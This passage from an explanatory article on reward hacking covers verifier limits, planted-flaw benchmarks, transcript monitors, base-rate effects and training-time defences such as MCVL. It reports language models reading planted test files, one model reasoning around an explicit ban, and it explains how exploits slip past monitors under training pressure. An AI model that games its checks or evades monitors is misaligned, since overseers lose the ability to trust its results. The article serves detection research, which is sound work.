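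Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this. No monitor that uses only the record can tell whether exploits exist, because it would raise the alarm just as often if every accepted answer were correct. No such monitor can guarantee the right label for any accepted answer. And no method that adjusts training from the record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct answers. The last limit holds even when training keeps the policy close to its original behaviour.

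These limits apply to guarantees, but training with a faulty verifier can still turn out well. In one of the researchers' simulations, correctness kept rising when exploits initially made up 10 per cent of accepted answers. When they made up 30 per cent, it rose and then fell, and when they made up half, it fell throughout. The third assumption is also easy to break in practice, because a person who reads the answers and understands the task, or a language model that knows the subject, brings in information from outside the record.

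Moya and colleagues restore some control by auditing individual accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. They use the audited exploits to push training away from similar answers, in a direction chosen not to slow the rise in the verifier's reward. To guarantee the result, they assume that the audits cover every exploit the policy produces and that the push is strong enough.

They tested the method on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers to new questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2 per cent were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2 per cent were.

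This exploit was easy to audit because it took one obvious form and made up 30 per cent of the model's answers from the start. If an exploit appeared once in 10,000 accepted answers, an audit of 250 would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including it.

### What no rulebook can certify

Moya and colleagues' difficulty is missing information. Pérez-Acle finds another one that remains even when the rule is known exactly and the checker can read all of an agent's code. The checker has to decide from the code whether a program may run, and it must back each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can express any computation and may run for ever. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

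| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

An example for the first rule is a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens a safe only if it finds one. Anyone can see the violation if the safe opens. If the puzzle has no solution, the program is harmless, but certifying this requires a proof that the search never ends. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. To certify it, a checker would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which has been an open problem since the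 eighteenth century.

A rulebook that never certifies a harmful program still leaves out some harmless ones, and these can be only slightly longer than the rulebook. For example, a program can contain the rulebook, open the safe if the rules certify it, and otherwise do nothing. Certifying this program would make it open the safe, so the rulebook can't certify it, and the program does nothing and is harmless.

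The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that reads the log of a finished episode, because the log is finite and the checker can examine all of it. It also doesn't apply to shields such as the one for the water tank, whose abstraction has a finite number of states. Time limits remove the problem in principle, since a checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case.

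Some rules avoid the difficulty because a finite record can show that a program has complied. One example is "Publish a signed statement before acting." Designers can also block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, without having to predict the attempt. Or they can accept an incomplete list of permitted programs, which is enough if it includes every program they must admit and none they must refuse.

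Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that ordinary programs seldom cause trouble for a checker. About 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running each one for 128 steps revealed every violation. Running them for only 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs of the longest length tested. But every checker that used less than the full time limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it. An optimiser selects its candidates for their score, so they aren't random, but they aren't necessarily written to defeat the checker either. The results for random programs are less reassuring when an optimiser gains more from the checker's mistakes.

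### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that combines three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system stays within the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

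The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, including methods no designer imagined, while tests cover only the situations somebody tries. Even an untrustworthy AI could write both a program and its proof, because a much simpler checker could confirm the proof. Software engineers already use narrower versions of this idea. In proof-carrying code, which Pérez-Acle discusses, each program comes with a proof that a machine can check. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier accepts only extensions it can prove safe.

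Pérez-Acle's theorem doesn't rule out the proposal, because its supporters don't need to certify every safe system. They need one system that is both useful and possible to certify, and they can reject the rest.

Critics focus on the world model and the specification. The eBPF verifier deals with memory and instructions, which engineers have defined exactly. Nobody has an equally exact description of how a new drug affects a body or how a piece of writing affects its readers. A proof based on a world model that left out radio waves would not have covered the evolved circuit that picked them up. The specification can have the same weakness as the Dafny examples, because a system proven to cause no listed harm may still cause one that nobody listed.

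Supporters can reply that a world model may include wide uncertainty, so that the proof holds across many ways the world might be. This protects against more surprises, but fewer systems can then be proved safe, just as no shield was possible for the water tank when the abstraction was too cautious.

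## Detecting exploits that pass the checks

An exploit that passes every check counts as a success in the results. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

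To see how scoring can have such a large effect, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, succeeding by cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if evaluators exclude the attempts that involved cheating, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's horizon at 40 per cent, but within it at 57 or 70 per cent. (METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates are rough at best.) Any correction for cheating also depends on detecting it, because undetected cheating counts as an honest success.

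### A second measurement

A measurement that the search doesn't use might not share the errors that the optimiser selects for, so Tang's finer grid and tests on physical robots are informative.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) used this method in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* on a model that generates the movements of simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. An operator can steer the simulated traffic along four channels: safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. The speed channel gives a higher score for moving and turning more slowly. An early version of the model responded to this channel about six times as strongly as the finished version, and the stronger response looked like better control.

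The researchers then measured what the score left out. They counted an agent as stalled if it moved less than 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and compared average speeds with those of the recorded traffic.

| Version | Rise in the speed channel's score | Agents stalled | Speed relative to recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Finished | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

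Lu and colleagues conclude that the early version met its target by bringing traffic to a halt. The stalling figure is weak evidence by itself, because about 63 per cent of the finished model's agents stall even without steering (many are presumably parked or waiting). The loss of speed distinguishes the two versions much more clearly. Whether this was reward hacking is also debatable, because the channel is meant to slow traffic and the early version did that. The score did not account for how much slowing the designers would accept.

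When two measurements disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't identify the cause. Programming benchmarks often compare an agent's scores on tests it can see with its scores on hidden tests. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) points out that one such benchmark, SpecBench, counts the whole gap as reward hacking, although deliberate exploits were rare in its results and most of the gap came from features that failed to work together.

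Kezendirane built a task in which the two causes can be told apart. A language-model agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by marking orders complete without doing the work, or by removing unfinished orders from the list. In three scripted runs with six orders, the visible score and the real progress are the same:

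| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders correct | Visible score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but got three wrong | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Did three orders and removed the other three | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column comes from a program that replays the run and undoes the suspected manipulation in the final state, by restoring the removed orders or clearing the unsupported marks. It then recomputes the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had inflated it. A run that failed without manipulation has nothing to undo, so its score stays the same.

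Designers could apply a similar test to the box by replaying the robot's actions in a simulator with a much firmer partition. If the box no longer reaches the shelf, the run depended on the weak partition. But designers have to suspect the partition before they can test it this way, so the method works better for confirming suspected exploits than for finding new ones.

### Planted flaws

If designers plant a flaw themselves, they can automatically record each time an optimiser uses it. In the box simulator, they might make one panel of the partition soft and log every time the box enters it.

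The text games that Roth and colleagues released in May 2026 use this principle. Besides the bugs and hidden solutions, some two-player games had a file that revealed the opponent's instructions, or one that let a player insert text into what the opponent read. Averaged over the four kinds of flaw, the twelve models hacked in a mean of 17.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one flaw poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but edited them in only 5.7 per cent. In separate experiments, most models hacked more as the games became harder, and explicit instructions not to hack reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

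In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 practical command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and had the operating system log every access to those files. Five models attempted the tasks with different warnings, and the table gives the share of runs in which each model used the planted files:

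| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Warning of an information leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

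Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers who knew about a specific flaw could fix it. The warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often with it than without it.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note they reproduce only describes the folder's contents. In one run, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The log records this in the same way as concealed cheating, although the two are very different. Breaches of an explicit ban are clearer. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files might still allow it to run them.

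The logs record only the use of planted exploits, so an agent that exploits some other weakness in a task counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They also tested four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2 per cent in EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate of exploiting one planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit others.

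Planted flaws may be more useful for testing a monitor, because the designers know which runs used a planted flaw and can count how many of those runs the monitor misses.

### Monitors that read the whole run

A monitor that reads the transcript of a run could in principle detect an exploit that nobody planted or anticipated. The monitor is often a language model that gives each transcript a suspicion score. Researchers commonly measure its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

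Quan and colleagues tested general-purpose models as monitors on RH-Detect, without training them for the task. Five models completed the whole test:

| Monitor | AUC | Accuracy | Honest items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

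Only about a fifth of the items come from collections of long runs in which an agent used tools. On those, the four best monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The long runs differ from the other items in their tasks and in how people labelled them, so length may not be the only cause. But the long runs most resemble an agent's working record, and the overall scores don't show how much weaker the monitors are on them.

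Training a monitor on known hacks helped unevenly. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six collections and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each collection. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one collection it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A version trained on free-form answers scored 0.997 on new answers of the same kind and 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, worse than guessing. Much of what such a monitor learns seems to be how its training examples look.

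On HackBench, Li and colleagues gave monitors the harder task of naming the exact commands that made up a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found on average 73 per cent of the hacking commands in a run, and 70 per cent of the commands it named were hacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 69 and 55 per cent. GLM-5.2 found only 33 per cent, even though the researchers had used it to insert the artificial hacks.

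Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so these results don't show how often a monitor would flag a run without one. The natural hacks may also be easier to detect than average, because Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen the runs for candidates before people checked them. Hacks that the model missed were unlikely to enter the collection.

### Hacking and honest failure

A monitor can easily mistake an honest failure with a high score for a hack. In Kezendirane's order-matching task, an agent based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B attempted an exploit in 14 of 60 runs and failed honestly in 35. Kezendirane then compared several monitors on these runs:

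| Monitor | Exploits caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a general definition of manipulation | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a list of two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the general definition | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUC here compares the exploits only with the 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress. Changing the small model's instructions mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. The more capable model separated the two groups better, but with only 14 exploits, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its AUC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93.

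The program did best because its rules describe exactly the exploits in the test. Kezendirane also tried an exploit that no rule or instruction mentioned. The agent finished two of its four orders, then added two unrelated orders to the list and completed those, raising the visible score from 50 to 67 per cent. The program missed all 25 of these runs. Gemini also missed them all, although most of its explanations described the extra orders accurately and its general definition covered any action that raises the score without real progress.

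The small model, using the list of forbidden actions, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. But every explanation it gave was wrong in the same way, stating that the agent had removed required orders. A person who checked the explanations would have found them false and might have dismissed the alarms. The test covered one scripted exploit in one artificial task, so the numbers may not carry over to other settings. The result does show that a monitor can flag a run containing an unfamiliar exploit without correctly identifying the exploit.

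Real runs can be far longer than these. Kezendirane cites Martin and Roger's finding that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A monitor also has to receive the whole record, and a METR test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 found that coverage can be incomplete.

### When exploits are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if exploits are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of runs contain an exploit, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of honest runs. In 10,000 runs:

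| | Exploit | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are real. To raise that to 90 per cent while catching as many exploits, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.1 per cent of honest runs.

About half the items in RH-Detect are hacks, so the monitors tested on it look more dependable than they would where hacks are rare. If exactly half are hacks, the figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mean that it catches about 89 per cent of them and that about 98 per cent of its alarms are real. If only 1 per cent of runs contained a hack, about 29 per cent of its alarms would be real, compared with about 2 per cent of GPT-5 Nano's.

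The share of alarms that are real rises as exploits become more common. At an exploit rate of 30 per cent, close to the rate for Claude Opus 5 with the planted files and no warning, about 89 per cent of the invented monitor's alarms would be real. A team therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often its optimiser cheats before it can interpret an alarm.

A monitor with many false alarms can still save reviewers work. In the invented example, reviewers who read the 585 flagged runs would find nine tenths of the exploits while reading only 6 per cent of the runs. They could also pass the flagged runs to a second monitor. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag 81 of the 90 exploits and about 25 of the 495 honest runs, so roughly three quarters of the remaining alarms would be real. But the second monitor adds little if both wrongly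 flag the same honest failures.

### Rejecting experience before the agent learns from it

Detection can also happen while an agent is learning. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose a method, MCVL, that screens each transition, meaning a single step of experience with its state, action, reward and next state. It works as follows:

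1. A learned reward model predicts the reward. If the actual reward is close to the prediction, the agent keeps the transition.
2. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a fixed number of steps on earlier experience alone, and the other trains for equally long on the same experience plus the new transition.
3. The method estimates the return of both copies, using the original agent's reward model and value estimates.
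4. The agent keeps the transition only if the copy that could learn from it scores at least as well as the other.

The estimated return for n steps of simulated behaviour is

Ĝ = Σ γᵗ · R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum runs from step 0 to step n − 1, R̂ is the reward model, and Q is the agent's estimate of everything that follows step n. Both stay fixed during the comparison, so a surprising new reward can't raise the standard by which the method assesses it.

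In one test, an agent moves a box up or down. The designers want the box to go up, and the agent loses a point whenever it moves the box down. A faulty cell at the bottom gives the agent 5 points per press, and the quickest way to press it repeatedly also pushes the box down. The reward model comes from a version without the faulty cell, so it doesn't predict the 5 points, and this mismatch triggers the check. The copy of the agent that learned from the bonus heads for the cell. The old estimates give that behaviour a lower return, so the agent discards the transition.

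Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary learning algorithms exploited the flaws. With MCVL, agents ended up performing the intended task about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

They also show that if the estimated return is within ε of the true return for both copies, the difference between the two estimates is wrong by at most 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε, but nothing ensures that ε is small.

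A small ε depends on early experience that contains no hacks. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions without the loophole, which they could build only because they knew where the loophole was. For the robots, random movement was enough, because it rarely triggered the exploits. One exploit required a robot arm to stay in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. In another test, where a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered, MCVL worked only when its simulated rollouts tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

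MCVL probably wouldn't catch the robot that pushes its box through the partition. The reward model would predict the reward of 1 for a box on the shelf, so the transition would pass without a check. Even if the check ran, the shorter route would raise the estimated return. The method is better suited to flaws that produce an unexpected reward than to flaws in the physics that make the expected reward easier to reach.

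In adversarial reward auditing, proposed in February 2026 for training language models, one model (the hacker) searches for answers that the reward model overrates, and another (the auditor) learns to recognise these exploits. Later training uses the auditor's output to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. The auditor doesn't depend on a fixed list of known hacks, but it can learn only from exploits that the hacker finds, and its output becomes part of what the trained model optimises.

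### Using an alarm as a reward or as a reason for a repair

Li and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch reward hacking but can become less reliable when the model is trained against the monitor's verdict.

The alarms can become misleading as the box robot shifts from slow presses to fast shoves. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the presses but only 10 per cent of the shoves. A run that delivers the box earns 1, or 0 if the monitor flags it. Ignoring discounting, a slow press earns 0.1 on average and a fast shove earns 0.9. If 95 per cent of the exploits are slow presses at first, the monitor catches 86 per cent of all exploits. Once training has replaced the presses with shoves, it catches 10 per cent. The designers see the alarms fall sharply, although every run is still an exploit.

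Training favours honest behaviour only if that behaviour gets more reward than the best-hidden exploit. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest deliveries, a robot that always succeeds through the doorway averages a reward of 0.95, slightly more than the shove. A robot that succeeds half the time averages only 0.475, so training favours the shove. Penalising alarms may therefore fail early in training and work only once the robot is good at the real task.

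The same monitor is much more useful if designers treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. If the robot shoves the box through the partition in 50 runs, and the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one alarm. A person who examines the flagged run can repair the contact physics or add a constraint that the box must pass through the doorway. The constraint then stops every shove, including those the monitor misses. A false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time, whereas it would discourage legitimate behaviour if alarms were used as a penalty in the reward.

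This advantage depends on the monitor recognising the exploit at least occasionally. Gemini flagged none of the 25 runs with extra orders, and a monitor that missed an exploit on every run would never prompt a repair. Repeated repairs also select for exploits that the monitor misses, because those survive. This selection is much weaker than in training, since designers may make a few dozen repairs, while a learning algorithm makes thousands or millions of updates.

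If designers include a monitor's verdict in the reward, they can keep a different monitor out of training and compare their alarm rates. If alarms fall for the monitor used in training but stay level for the other, the optimiser has probably learned to avoid detection. If both fall, exploits may have become rarer, or both monitors may be missing new ones.
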